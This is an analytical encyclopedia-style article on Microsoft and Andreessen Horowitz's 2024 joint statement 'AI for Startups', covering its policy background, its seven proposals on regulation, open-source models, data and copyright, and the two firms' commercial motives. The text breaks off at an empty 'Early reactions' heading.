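# Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 joint statement "AI for Startups"

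## How Microsoft and a16z came to sign a joint statement, 2023 to October 2024

*AI for startups* (2024) is a short joint statement on American AI policy, which Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published on 1 November 2024. The signatories were Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chairman and chief executive; Brad Smith, its vice chair and president; and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z. Their seven proposals favour open-source models, competition, access to training data and rules aimed at misuse. Microsoft sells computing power through its Azure cloud and has worked with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, since 2019. a16z invests in startups. In a letter to a California senator, a16z (2024) said it had over $35 billion in committed capital and had invested in nearly 100 companies developing AI.

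An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such a model "open source", but stricter definitions of open-source AI also require a free licence and openness about the training data and code. "AI for Startups" uses "open source" throughout without defining it. Use-based regulation governs what people do with an AI system, including misuse. Development-based regulation puts duties on whoever trains or releases a model, such as a safety test or a licence. Fair use is the doctrine in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and AI developers rely on it to defend training on other people's work. Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It became an issue because Congress had not regulated AI by 2024 and California was trying to.

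### Microsoft asks for a licensing regime

Eighteen months before the joint statement, Microsoft wanted more regulation of AI developers. In *Governing AI*, a policy paper dated 25 May 2023, Smith split the technology into layers and proposed different rules for each. For the top layer, where people use AI applications, he favored use-based regulation and thought existing law would mostly be enough. For example, a bank that may not discriminate when it grants mortgages may not discriminate with an AI system either.

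In the layer below, Smith wanted new law for a small class of "highly capable" models and a new government agency to administer that law. A developer would need a licence to develop or deploy such a model. To get one, it might have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities and have both its own staff and outside experts test the model before release. Monitoring would continue after release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for a licensing regime the week before, and Smith endorsed the request.

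Smith admitted that nobody had settled which models would count. He wrote that the computing power used in training was an imperfect proxy for what a model can do and was unlikely to last, but he was willing to start there and move to a threshold based on capabilities. He also said the aim was to regulate only the few models at the frontier and leave the existing range of AI models alone.

Smith wanted a second licence for operators of the datacentres running these models. They would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards and, for sensitive uses, know who their customers were. Developers of powerful models would have to use licensed datacentres, though they could build and license their own. Smith also wrote that many experts thought model weights had to be kept secret for security. That is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later signed about open-weight models, whose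 weights are published.

Smith also made the case in person. "We would benefit from a new agency here in the United States," he said in remarks reported in GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* On 12 September 2023 he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. His written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), supported a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley under which an independent oversight body would license advanced models. Smith told the senators that most AI models needed no new legislation, but that the risks of the most capable ones were too important to leave to self-regulation alone. He again asked for licences for cloud operators. He added that Congress would have to consider how licensing would affect open-source models, but did not say what effect he expected.

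By February 2024 Microsoft was answering a different set of officials, competition regulators, who were asking whether AI would let new companies enter the market or entrench existing ones. Microsoft (2024) responded with eleven "AI Access Principles", which Smith announced at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. He compared them to the Windows Principles of 2006, which the company published after more than fifteen years of controversy and litigation over its position in operating systems.

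Some of the commitments were fairly concrete. Microsoft said it would not use non-public information gained when other developers built or ran models on Azure to compete with those models. It would let customers export their data easily if they wanted to move to another cloud provider. Developers could sell AI software to Azure customers either through Microsoft's marketplace or directly. Microsoft described the commitments as a self-regulatory initiative, and no regulator had ordered them. Parts of the text, including a pledge not to "tilt the playing field", reappear almost unchanged in the joint statement nine months later, as advice to regulators.

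### a16z, the cartel and Little Tech

In the summer of 2023, on a podcast that a16z sponsors, Andreessen explained why he thought a large company might ask for regulation. Confino (2023) reported his theory for Fortune that July in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*. Andreessen drew a comparison with Prohibition, when the "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining the country and the "bootleggers" stood to get rich if the government banned it. He said AI had both groups, and that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel."

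Complying with regulation, he said, takes lawyers, policy staff and people who know the regulators. Large firms can afford them and startups can't, so even a rule that applies equally to everyone keeps newcomers out. He thought the lobbying was also meant to protect the large firms from open-source competition.

This is weak evidence of anyone's motives. Andreessen's main example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and he named no companies. When Confino asked which ones he meant, a16z declined to say. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, itself a large company. But Smith had published his licensing plan less than two months earlier, and it is hard to read the accusation as excluding Microsoft. A year later, Fortune (2024) described a similar worry that regulation would benefit a handful of AI developers at the expense of wider competition,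 and listed Microsoft among those developers.

On 5 July 2024 the two founders, Andreessen and Horowitz, turned the argument into a political programme in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They used "Little Tech" to mean technology startups, as opposed to the Big Tech incumbents, and called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. They wrote that incumbents begin as startups and then "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by getting laws passed that new firms cannot cope with.

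Their complaints went well beyond AI. They objected to federal agencies' pursuit of the blockchain industry and said the same was starting to happen to AI. They also objected to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, pressure on banks to drop startups as customers, and defence procurement that favoured established contractors. They asked for more high-skilled immigration, more nuclear power, looser rules in health care, education and housing, and a government-wide effort to help American technology companies abroad. The joint statement would describe the agenda as a set of ideas for promoting AI innovation. That is a generous summary, since AI comes up only a few times in the agenda, which contains no scheme for regulating it.

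One item on the list was Andreessen and Horowitz's complaint that regulators were stopping large companies from buying startups. This complicates their opposition to Big Tech, because a venture investor can dislike large companies as rivals and still want them as buyers.

The founders promised to back or oppose politicians on this one issue, regardless of party. Later in July they announced they would support Donald Trump for president. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that the Republican Party adopted a platform that month promising to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI.

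### The fight over SB 1047

Meanwhile a16z was fighting SB 1047, a bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced in February 2024. It was a fairly pure example of development-based regulation. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed it that June, the bill covered models whose training both took more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and used computing power costing more than $100 million. It also covered new models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

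Before training such a model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, make it possible to shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol specifying the tests it would run. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", which included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside audits would begin in 2028.

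However, the bill was less strict than Smith's 2023 proposals in that it did not require a licence. It did require operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training a covered model, a rule that closely resembled one of his proposals.

Wiener and a16z argued about the bill by letter. On 1 July, Wiener (2024) wrote *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, addressed to the firm and to Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains new startups. He said that the bill applied only to the largest laboratories and did not cover startups at all, and that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations. Supporters likewise told The Markup that the vast majority of startups would never meet the thresholds. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode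 Justice.

a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied on 2 August. He wrote that AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. The support he offered was that several had *raised* more than that from investors, which is a different thing. He also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number would soon triple. But that figure was the threshold for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. For training a model from scratch the bar was 10^26. The cost condition blunts his point about growth as well, because as computing gets cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations may fall below $100 million and drop out of the bill.

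a16z was on firmer ground about fine-tuning, where the text set no minimum cost. Ramaswamy went further and claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would come under the law. The committee's analysis suggests otherwise, since it reserved the word "developer" for those who used enough computing power to cross a threshold, but a startup's lawyer might well have wanted that in writing.

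He had a better argument about open models, which held even if the bill did not cover startups. Many startups build on models that larger developers give away. If those developers fear liability for what others do with the weights, they may stop releasing them, and startups would lose their cheapest input. Meta made much the same point to lawmakers. Wiener answered that the shutdown duty ended once a model left its developer's possession. He seems to have been right about the June text, which classed even an unmodified copy as a "derivative" and required developers to shut down only the derivatives they controlled. But a cautious developer might still have stopped releasing weights for fear of liability.

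The letter came close to a general theory of AI regulation. Ramaswamy wrote that California should punish bad conduct, and that existing law already made it a crime to build bioweapons or mount large cyberattacks. He argued that the United States normally regulates technology once a product reaches consumers, and does not regulate research. He judged the bill's benefits too small to justify its costs. The November statement, which Microsoft also signed, again makes misuse the target of regulation and compares benefits with costs.

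The bill changed after he wrote. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that Wiener had removed the new oversight division and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the final version applied to a company that modified someone else's covered model only if it spent $10 million or more, which addressed much of the complaint about fine-tuning. The bill kept its core duties, which Fortune (2024) described in late August as safety testing, a full shutdown capability and a written safety plan that the developer had to keep for five years after the model was no longer available.

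In Microsoft's clearest statement on the bill, Robyn Hines, who ran its state government affairs, told KQED that the company had no position, would prefer federal legislation and would keep working with Wiener. The Markup suggested otherwise, reporting in a passage about how loudly the technology giants opposed the bill that Microsoft, Meta and Google had all sent lawmakers lengthy letters. But it quoted opposition from Meta and Google and nothing from Microsoft, so the direct statement to KQED deserves more weight. Microsoft could also have sent a long letter of objections without formally opposing the bill.

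Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, for reasons that overlapped only in part with a16z's. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) made a use-based objection, that the bill ignored whether a system was operating in a high-risk setting and imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large model performed them. He also complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. a16z had the opposite concern, that the bill would reach too many developers. Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and said that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act.

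The joint statement followed a month later, four days before the presidential election of 5 November. Andreessen had accused large companies of wanting a cartel sixteen months earlier, and four months earlier he and Horowitz had described incumbents using regulation to shut startups out. Smith, who signed the statement with them, had asked the Senate for the kind of licensing regime they warned against. The statement does not call for licences or a new agency, nor does it say whether Microsoft had given up the idea of licensing. "AI for Startups" acknowledges that the two companies "might not agree on everything" but does not list their disagreements.

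## What the statement of 1 November 2024 proposed

The two firms' points of agreement fill seven bullet points, about half of the published text. In its preamble, "AI for Startups" compares AI to the printing press, electricity and the internet, and argues that today's policy choices will determine whether the United States keeps producing successful startups.

The signatories also give each side a role. Microsoft pays for computing infrastructure on a scale that, in their words, "only a Big Tech company with our scope and size can afford". Startups experiment and grow on the resulting platform, which they say will be affordable and open to everyone. The word "only" is too strong, because in its February principles Microsoft had listed smaller specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave and OVH among the owners of AI datacentres, and expected government-funded computing centres to contribute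 too.

The joint statement presents large technology companies as suppliers and small ones as their customers. Four months earlier, in the Little Tech Agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz had described incumbents as "out to strangle startup competition in the cradle". The joint statement quotes the agenda's phrase "freedom to research, to invent, to create jobs, to build the future", but omits the surrounding promise to fight for startups with all of a16z's resources.

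### Regulation and the benefit-cost test

The first proposal, on regulation, starts from the commercial aim that American AI law should help American technology companies succeed around the world. The July agenda had stated the same aim, but "against a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU". Nadella and colleagues name neither and refer only to a new global competition in AI.

"AI for Startups" asks lawmakers to take a "science and standards-based approach" to regulation that concentrates on how people apply and misuse technology. It says governments should adopt a rule only if its benefits outweigh its costs, including the burden on startups. Laws meant to reduce harm from AI should, it says, focus on "the risk of bad actors misusing AI" and avoid creating new barriers for new businesses.

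A bad actor is someone who means to do harm, such as a fraudster who clones a voice to rob a pensioner. A law aimed at the fraudster creates no new paperwork for the company that trained the voice model, which is why the approach appeals to startups. But "application" covers much more than misuse. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system in good faith and the system misses tumours, nobody has misused anything. A regulator of applications could still reasonably set accuracy standards for hospitals, while a regulator who looked mainly for bad actors would give the case low priority. "AI for Startups" uses "application" and "bad actors" in the same paragraph and doesn't explain how they fit together.

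A focus on misuse also doesn't settle who has to act. A law could require developers to check, before release, whether a model would help someone build a bioweapon, which would put the duty on the developer even though the danger comes from a bad actor. SB 1047 partly took this approach. The signatories seem to have wanted duties on users, although their wording doesn't quite exclude a law that puts duties on developers.

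The benefit-cost test is the most exact part of the statement, and an example with invented figures shows how it would work. Suppose a safety rule costs 40 firms $2 million a year each, or $80 million in total. Suppose also that without the rule there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion, and that the rule removes this risk completely. The expected benefit is the probability multiplied by the loss:

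$100 billion × 1/1,000 = $100 million a year

The rule passes by $20 million. If the chance were actually 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit would drop to $10 million and the rule would fail. The break-even chance is $80 million divided by $100 billion, or 1 in 1,250.

The two cases differ only in the estimated probability of a very rare event. There is no long record of such disasters, so two experts can differ by a factor of ten and neither can show that the other is wrong. Averaging the two estimates doesn't help much. An official who thought them equally likely would calculate an expected benefit of $55 million and reject the rule. An official who accepted the estimate of 1 in 1,000 but thought the rule would remove only half of the risk would also reject it.

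The test also puts the burden of proof on the regulator. Nadella and colleagues want regulation "only if" its benefits outweigh its costs, so if nobody can tell whether they do, there is no rule. They give an instruction about counting costs but don't explain how to count benefits, such as how to treat an unlikely catastrophe. The costs they want counted are those of "unnecessary bureaucratic burdens", but the test is supposed to determine whether a burden is necessary.

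The concern about startups is still reasonable. In the same invented example, $2 million is a fifth of a startup's annual revenue of $10 million, but only 0.001% of a large company's $200 billion. The $80 million total doesn't reflect this difference because it counts each firm's $2 million alike. If some of the startups close, their customers lose a supplier and the large company loses a competitor, and a careful analyst would add that loss to the cost of the rule.

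One answer would be to exempt small firms. If 30 of the 40 firms were small, exempting them would cut the cost to $20 million. The rule would then break even at 1 in 5,000, provided the exempt firms had contributed very little of the risk. The signatories don't suggest an exemption or a size threshold.

Congress could turn this proposal into law by requiring an agency to publish its calculations before regulating. Congress would first have to decide which harms count, over how many years, and whose probability estimates to use. The "science and standards-based approach" is much further from being a rule because the signatories name no standards.

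### Competition and choice

In the second proposal, Nadella and colleagues ask regulators to let providers offer many kinds of model, "proprietary and open source, large and small", and to let developers choose among them wherever they are building. They say regulators should not favour any one platform, and developers should be free to decide how they distribute and sell their work. They argue that choice and broad access lead to innovation and competition.

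This proposal largely restates Microsoft's February pledge as advice, with less detail. The pledge specified that developers on Microsoft's Azure marketplace could use its payment system for a modest fee or sell licences outside it for no fee, and anyone could check whether Microsoft kept that promise. The joint statement gives no such terms for the freedom to sell, and it omits the pledges about developers' private data and about switching to a rival cloud.

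It is hard to tell from the statement what a regulator would do differently. Providers were already free to offer a broad array of models, and in February Microsoft counted more than 1,600 on its own service. The text could reflect a concern that future safety rules might drive some of these models off the market, in which case regulators would only have to hold back. It could also reflect a concern that a dominant platform might restrict what developers can use or sell, in which case regulators would have to intervene and would need a rule defining which restrictions were unlawful.

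### Open-source models

Nadella and colleagues reason about open-source models by analogy with open-source software, which they say has let companies of every size build quickly and safely. They make one argument about access and another about security, and a reader could accept either without the other.

The access argument is that training a capable model costs more than most startups can spend, but a startup can download a model that another company has published, fine-tune it on its own material (legal contracts, say) and sell the result. The startup doesn't need to negotiate with the original developer, and it can adapt the model in ways that developer never planned for.

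There is decent evidence that people use such models on a large scale. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, a report on AI training published in May 2025, noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had released models with downloadable weights, and that users had downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times in a month. That figure doesn't measure how many downloads led to a business. A startup that uses a free model also still has to buy the computing power to run it.

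The security argument for open models is that more people can examine them for vulnerabilities. With ordinary software this works because an outsider can read the code, find the faulty line and propose a correction. A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that nobody can read in that way, so outsiders mostly have to experiment on the model to see how it behaves. Having the weights makes this easier, since researchers can run any test without the developer's permission. If they find a flaw, the developer can publish a better version but can't make people stop using the old one. The signatories write only that open models "offer the promise" of security benefits. They don't discuss people who download a model to misuse it, which is the starting point for the safety objections.

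"AI for Startups" asks regulators and other decision-makers to adopt a framework that "protects open source". It doesn't say what open source needs protection from. The phrase could mean that anyone may publish model weights without a licence, that developers aren't liable for what others do with those weights, or merely that new rules should not make open release harder than it already is.

The missing definition of "open source" becomes a practical problem here, because a law protecting open source would have to define which models qualify. The U.S. Copyright Office contrasted the terms on two models. Microsoft released Phi-4 under the MIT licence, which is short and very permissive. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds permission from any company with more than 700 million monthly users. Llama 4 is open enough for nearly every startup, but it would fail a definition that required a licence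 available to everyone.

### Open data commons

The fourth proposal is addressed to governments, and not only the American one, since Nadella and colleagues hope for a growing supply of data "around the globe". They want governments to lead by releasing their own data sets and to make sure startups can easily access open data commons, which are pools of accessible data managed in the public interest. Their reason is that every AI developer needs data.

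This is one of the more practical requests, because a government that holds weather records or old court decisions can publish them in a usable format. But the signatories don't name any data sets or say who would run the pools, who would pay for them or how to handle personal information. Some words also seem to be missing where they ask for releases "useful for AI cultural institutions and libraries", which may mean that libraries and museums should contribute data for AI, or that the data should be useful to them.

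The signatories could have given another reason for open training data, which the legal scholars Lemley and Casey (2021) give in *Fair Learning*. Outsiders who can inspect the data are more likely to discover, for instance, that a photo-recognition system is bad at identifying people from minorities.

### The right to learn

A public data pool would hold only part of what developers want. The fifth proposal concerns copyrighted works, which include most books, articles, songs and photographs from the past century. Nadella and colleagues argue that copyright exists to encourage authors and publishers to produce new work, and that it should not override "the public's right to learn from these works". They conclude that nobody should use copyright to stop machines from learning from data "in the same way as people". They add that knowledge and unprotected facts should stay free and accessible,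 even when a protected work contains them.

That last point is mostly settled law. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, states that copyright covers only the expression of an idea or fact. It quotes the Supreme Court's 1985 remark that "No author may copyright his ideas or the facts he narrates." Anyone may read a history of the Civil War and write another using the same dates and battles. However, a compilation of facts can have copyright even though the facts in it do not. The law also does not guarantee that facts will be "accessible," since a publisher can put uncopyrightable facts behind a paywall.

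The dispute is over whether training is like reading. Unlike a person reading a book, a developer copies the works several times, in steps the U.S. Copyright Office has described. The developer downloads the works, moves them between storage systems, converts them to other formats, filters them and copies the finished data set to fast storage. The training software then makes temporary copies as it feeds the works to the model in batches. The finished weights sometimes contain memorised passages, in which case someone who copies the weights may also infringe copyright, even if they had no part in the training. This matters to the startups in the open-source proposal because downloading a model means copying its weights.

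Developers copy whole works to extract the facts and patterns in them, and the question is mainly whether they may do that copying, even if the facts themselves are free to use. Under American law the copying needs a legal justification, usually fair use. Courts judge fair use by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and the effect on the market for it.

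The phrase "right to learn" leaves out this step. The argument is roughly that people may learn from published works without asking, that machines learn as people do, and that machines may therefore learn from those works without asking. The U.S. Copyright Office rejected both premises. People don't have an unlimited right to copy in order to learn, since a student who copied every book in a library for private study could not rely on fair use. Machines also learn differently in ways that matter to copyright, because people keep imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas training involves perfect copies and yields a model that can produce new material at superhuman speed and scale. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) summarizes the objection: "humans read; AI systems copy." Judges have disagreed about the comparison, and Manatt's *Making Sense of the First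 Two Gen AI Fair Use Rulings* describes one judge calling it "inapt" two days after another had relied on it.

Even if the argument about human learning fails, developers can still have a good case for fair use. The same U.S. Copyright Office report concluded that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied data set will "often be transformative", meaning that the copying serves a new purpose, which counts in favour of fair use. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) lists half a dozen works by copyright scholars who think copying for training is fair use.

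Lemley and Casey are among them, and their case is stronger than the one in the joint statement because it depends on why the developer copies. A self-driving car's software needs photographs of stop signs to learn what a stop sign looks like, and has no use for the photographer's choice of lighting. The developer copies the whole photograph only to reach something that copyright was never meant to cover. Lemley and Casey also argue that nobody could license every work in a training set that may have thousands of separate owners, so a right to refuse would stop the training without getting the owners paid. They don't claim that machines learn just as people do, and call machines "remarkably slow learners" that may need millions of stored examples.

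They also accept a limit on fair use, which becomes much harder to claim if a developer trains a system to produce songs in the style of Ariana Grande, because the developer is then seeking the expression itself. The U.S. Copyright Office thought this problem was wider than one singer, because language models learn how writers select and arrange words over long passages, and expression consists of those choices. The joint statement contains no limit of this kind.

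a16z had made a different argument to the same office. In comments that the U.S. Copyright Office quoted, the firm warned that copyright liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models, and relied on fair use decisions that had made search engines and video game emulators possible. That argument concedes the copying and defends it. In the joint statement, Nadella and colleagues never mention fair use, copying, licences or payment to authors.

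The signatories don't ask for a change in the law, though Congress could make their proposal a rule by, for instance, enacting an exception for training on works a developer had lawfully acquired. Their complaint that people might "co-opt" copyright suggests they thought existing law already supported their position and wanted courts and officials to read it that way.

### Investment, procurement and skills

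In the last two proposals, Nadella and colleagues ask for public money. They want the federal government to invest in AI, for the sake of innovation, national security and economic opportunity, and to "examine" how it buys technology so that more startups can sell to it. They give no amount and don't say whether the money should go to research, computing power or purchases. The procurement request, which an agency could satisfy by commissioning a review, is milder than its source. In July, Andreessen and Horowitz had complained that defence and intelligence purchasing was "more wired than ever to favor big incumbents".

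On skills, the signatories ask for digital literacy programmes, training and retraining to help people use AI tools and "secure jobs in an AI-driven economy". This is the closest they come to acknowledging that AI might put some people out of work. In February, Microsoft had presented training as something it funded itself, including through a partnership with the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, while noting that government bodies could bring such programmes to far more people. In the November statement, the funding is to come from "policy". Legislatures know how to fund training courses, so this would be easy to put into law, but the signatories don't say which level of government should pay or how many people the training should reach.

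### Omissions

"AI for Startups" doesn't name a bill, threshold, agency or budget in its seven proposals. It doesn't mention SB 1047, which had been vetoed a month earlier, or state laws in general. It also doesn't raise pre-emption, despite Microsoft's stated preference for federal legislation. Its phrase "U.S. AI laws and regulations" could mean federal law alone or state law as well.

The statement has larger gaps on safety. The signatories mention "safety" and "security" mostly as benefits that open models and market competition will bring. They don't discuss testing models before release, accidents in which a system does unintended damage, or loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down a system they have built. Neither accidents nor loss of control involves a bad actor, so a law that followed the statement closely would give both little attention.

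The signatories ask for limited regulation and assume that there will be laws to "mitigate AI harm". A law that raised the penalties for fraud committed with AI would probably satisfy all seven proposals. Requiring developers to test their largest models would go against the emphasis on misuse, but it would meet the one criterion the signatories set if its benefits exceeded its costs.

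## Motives and reactions

"AI for Startups" explains the alliance in very general terms. It says that "this is not about our differences", that Big Tech and Little Tech can work together on public policy, and that people should look for common ground in a "tumultuous time". It adds that both firms know something about "the little guy working to achieve greatness from their garage". It doesn't say who approached whom or what either side gave up to reach agreement.

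Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) returned to the joint statement in *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, a podcast episode released on election day, 5 November. In their published summary, they promised to discuss the policies startups need, disputes about censorship among AI safety advocates, and how to regulate powerful companies without restricting Little Tech. They ended the summary with "It's time to find common ground!" In April, they had devoted another episode, *Politics & the Future of Tech with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), to why the political interests of Big Tech "conflict with a positive technological future". The November summary leaves unclear how Microsoft, one of the largest Big Tech companies, had since become an ally.

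### Andreessen's account of the White House meeting

Late that month Andreessen gave a more dramatic reason for a16z's politics, telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that Biden officials planned to control a small number of large AI companies and leave no room for others. "They said don't even start startups," he recalled, in a passage the Washington Examiner quoted in *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*. In December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials had said "don't do AI startups", which is closer to advice for an investor. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reported that he left the meetings believing the government would let only a couple of cooperative companies thrive.

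Andreessen gave his fullest account in a January 2025 New York Times interview, excerpted in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*. He said that he and Horowitz had met senior White House staff in May 2024 and were told that AI would be "a function of two or three large companies". When they asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, which was "just math and code on the internet", the officials allegedly replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do it again.

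If this is accurate, it explains the Little Tech Agenda two months later and the request for a framework that "protects open source". It also makes Microsoft an odd choice of partner, because it would have been an obvious candidate for one of the two or three companies.

But there are reasons to doubt it. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, printed the Rogan version and added, "Citation, very obviously, needed." Altman, who had been in meetings between the administration and AI companies, told Weiss, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing." Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* also quoted him doubting that the administration was competent enough to carry out such a plan. Altman had an interest in the matter, since OpenAI would presumably have been one of the protected companies.

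The administration's record doesn't fit the story well either. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Klein (2025) told Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, that by Buchanan's own account the measures were voluntary and the government had asked only for safety data. Horowitz had also told a milder version of the story, quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, in which he complained that White House officials thought they knew "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". That is a forecast about the cost of training, and many people in the industry shared it. A venture investor could have mistaken a blunt statement of that forecast for an announcement of policy.

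David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser and a political opponent of the officials concerned, said in March 2026 that Andreessen's claim was true, according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026). The meeting probably took place and probably alarmed the two founders, but the evidence that officials intended to forbid AI startups is still mainly the founders' own recollection.

### What Microsoft stood to gain

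Microsoft can profit from open models that it didn't make, because startups buy computing power even to run free models. Microsoft (2023) told the U.S. Copyright Office that it both developed and licensed AI models, and that more than 85% of Fortune 100 companies used Azure AI. Its customers also included startups. In the week of the joint statement, Transformer reported that Microsoft expected its AI business to reach $10 billion in annual revenue the following quarter.

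Venture capital firms can also introduce Microsoft to customers. Microsoft's *Accelerate Together* (2025) describes an event where Jay Parikh, a Microsoft executive, told investors that the company was "figuring out what we can tackle with your portfolio teams". Microsoft's *5 startups to watch* also advertises credits for startups that join the company's support programme. Good relations with a16z were probably useful to the Azure sales staff, though nobody has shown that sales were the reason for the statement.

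The partnership with OpenAI, which kept its best models closed, gave Microsoft a reason to be less keen on open models. Storyboard18 reported that Nadella has described the relationship as mutually beneficial, with Microsoft's money helping OpenAI grow and OpenAI's research speeding up Microsoft's own work. But Microsoft was also starting to offer customers a choice of models. Transformer noted that users of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had just gained access to models from Anthropic and Google. The same issue reported that some OpenAI board members and investors wanted to end OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Azure so that Amazon could sell its models too. A developer who preferred Amazon's cloud might have thought that arrangement gave Azure an unfair advantage.

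Copyright was a more direct financial risk. In 2023, Smith and Nowbar promised in *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers* that Microsoft would defend commercial customers if third parties sued them for infringement over the use of its Copilots or their output, and would pay any judgment or settlement. Customers had to use the built-in filters, avoid trying to produce infringing material, and have the rights to whatever they fed into the system. In November 2023, Microsoft extended the promise to output from its Azure OpenAI Service.

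This promise gave Microsoft a clear reason to want a broad "right to learn", although it mostly covers a model's output rather than the training that such a right would protect. A court could allow the training and still find that a particular output copied somebody's song, and Microsoft would then have to pay. Smith and Nowbar had also written that authors should keep control of their rights and "earn a healthy return on their creations". The joint statement, which Smith also signed, contains nothing similar.

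Microsoft was also under scrutiny from competition regulators. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company to provide information about their AI investments and partnerships, for a market study that accused none of them of wrongdoing. In late November, after the joint statement, Bloomberg reported that the commission had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that included its cloud and AI businesses. An endorsement from a firm that claims to represent startups would be useful to a company under such scrutiny. This motive is inferred from the timing, however, and Microsoft had been making similar promises about competition since February.

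### What a16z stood to gain

a16z had been fairly open about its interest. a16z (2023) told the Copyright Office that it invests in companies that build and rely on AI, and that its chief concern was to keep responsibly designed AI "lawful to create and open to use". Its investments included Character.AI, xAI and the French developer Mistral, according to TechCrunch. In late November 2024, Transformer reported that it was in talks to lead an investment of up to $200 million in Black Forest Labs, at a valuation of more than $1 billion.

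Some of the companies a16z had invested in publish their model weights and others keep them secret, so a16z would benefit from rules that allowed both. Both a16z and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, a closed developer. Not all of a16z's companies were small. xAI, for example, was reportedly raising money that autumn at a valuation of $45 billion.

Andreessen was also an early investor in Facebook, now Meta, and joined its board, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He was still a director in November 2024. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so a law protecting open release would have helped it at least as much as any startup. The joint statement identifies Andreessen only by his position at a16z.

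The signatories' commercial interests don't refute their proposals. Microsoft may sell more computing time if the government publishes its weather records, but the records would still be useful to farmers. Andreessen's theory about bootleggers has the same limit, since a licensing regime could both protect large companies from competition and prevent a disaster. The signatories' interests matter more when readers have to take their word for something, such as how much a rule would cost startups. These interests also make the agreement between the two firms weaker evidence for the proposals. Outsiders have some reason to trust a policy that real opponents agree on, but a16z's companies are Microsoft customers.

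### The case against "Little Tech"

The most hostile account of a16z's motives came before the joint statement. In *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Dave Karpf (2024), who studies digital politics at George Washington University, called the July agenda "just a VC wish list". He argued that a16z opposes Big Tech only where it competes with a16z's own companies, and is happy for Big Tech to buy those companies because a sale is how investors get their money out. He thought the firm wanted a hands-off approach to AI simply because it owned a lot of AI startups.

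The agenda's complaints about blocked acquisitions and the proposed tax on unrealised gains were good evidence for his view. Andreessen had said of the tax that "venture capital just ends", as Fortune (2024) reported in July. Gary Shapiro, who runs the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, later denied any general split between large and small technology companies. "They agree on everything," he said, as quoted in Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington*.

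Charles Hudson, who invests in very young companies, disagreed. He told Gazetteer SF that the priorities of startups and giants such as Meta had diverged, partly because the giants controlled so much of the distribution of new products. Startups have no money or time for lobbying, so their investors do it. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that the firm wanted to stop incumbents from using regulation to entrench themselves.

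Karpf seems right about the agenda as a whole but less so about AI. Founders and investors can want different things, as when an investor wants to sell and the founder wants to stay independent, but both save money if the startup can build on a free model. The joint statement also leaves out mergers and taxes, where a16z's demands most plainly served investors. The alliance with Microsoft would not have surprised Karpf, though.

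### Early reactions

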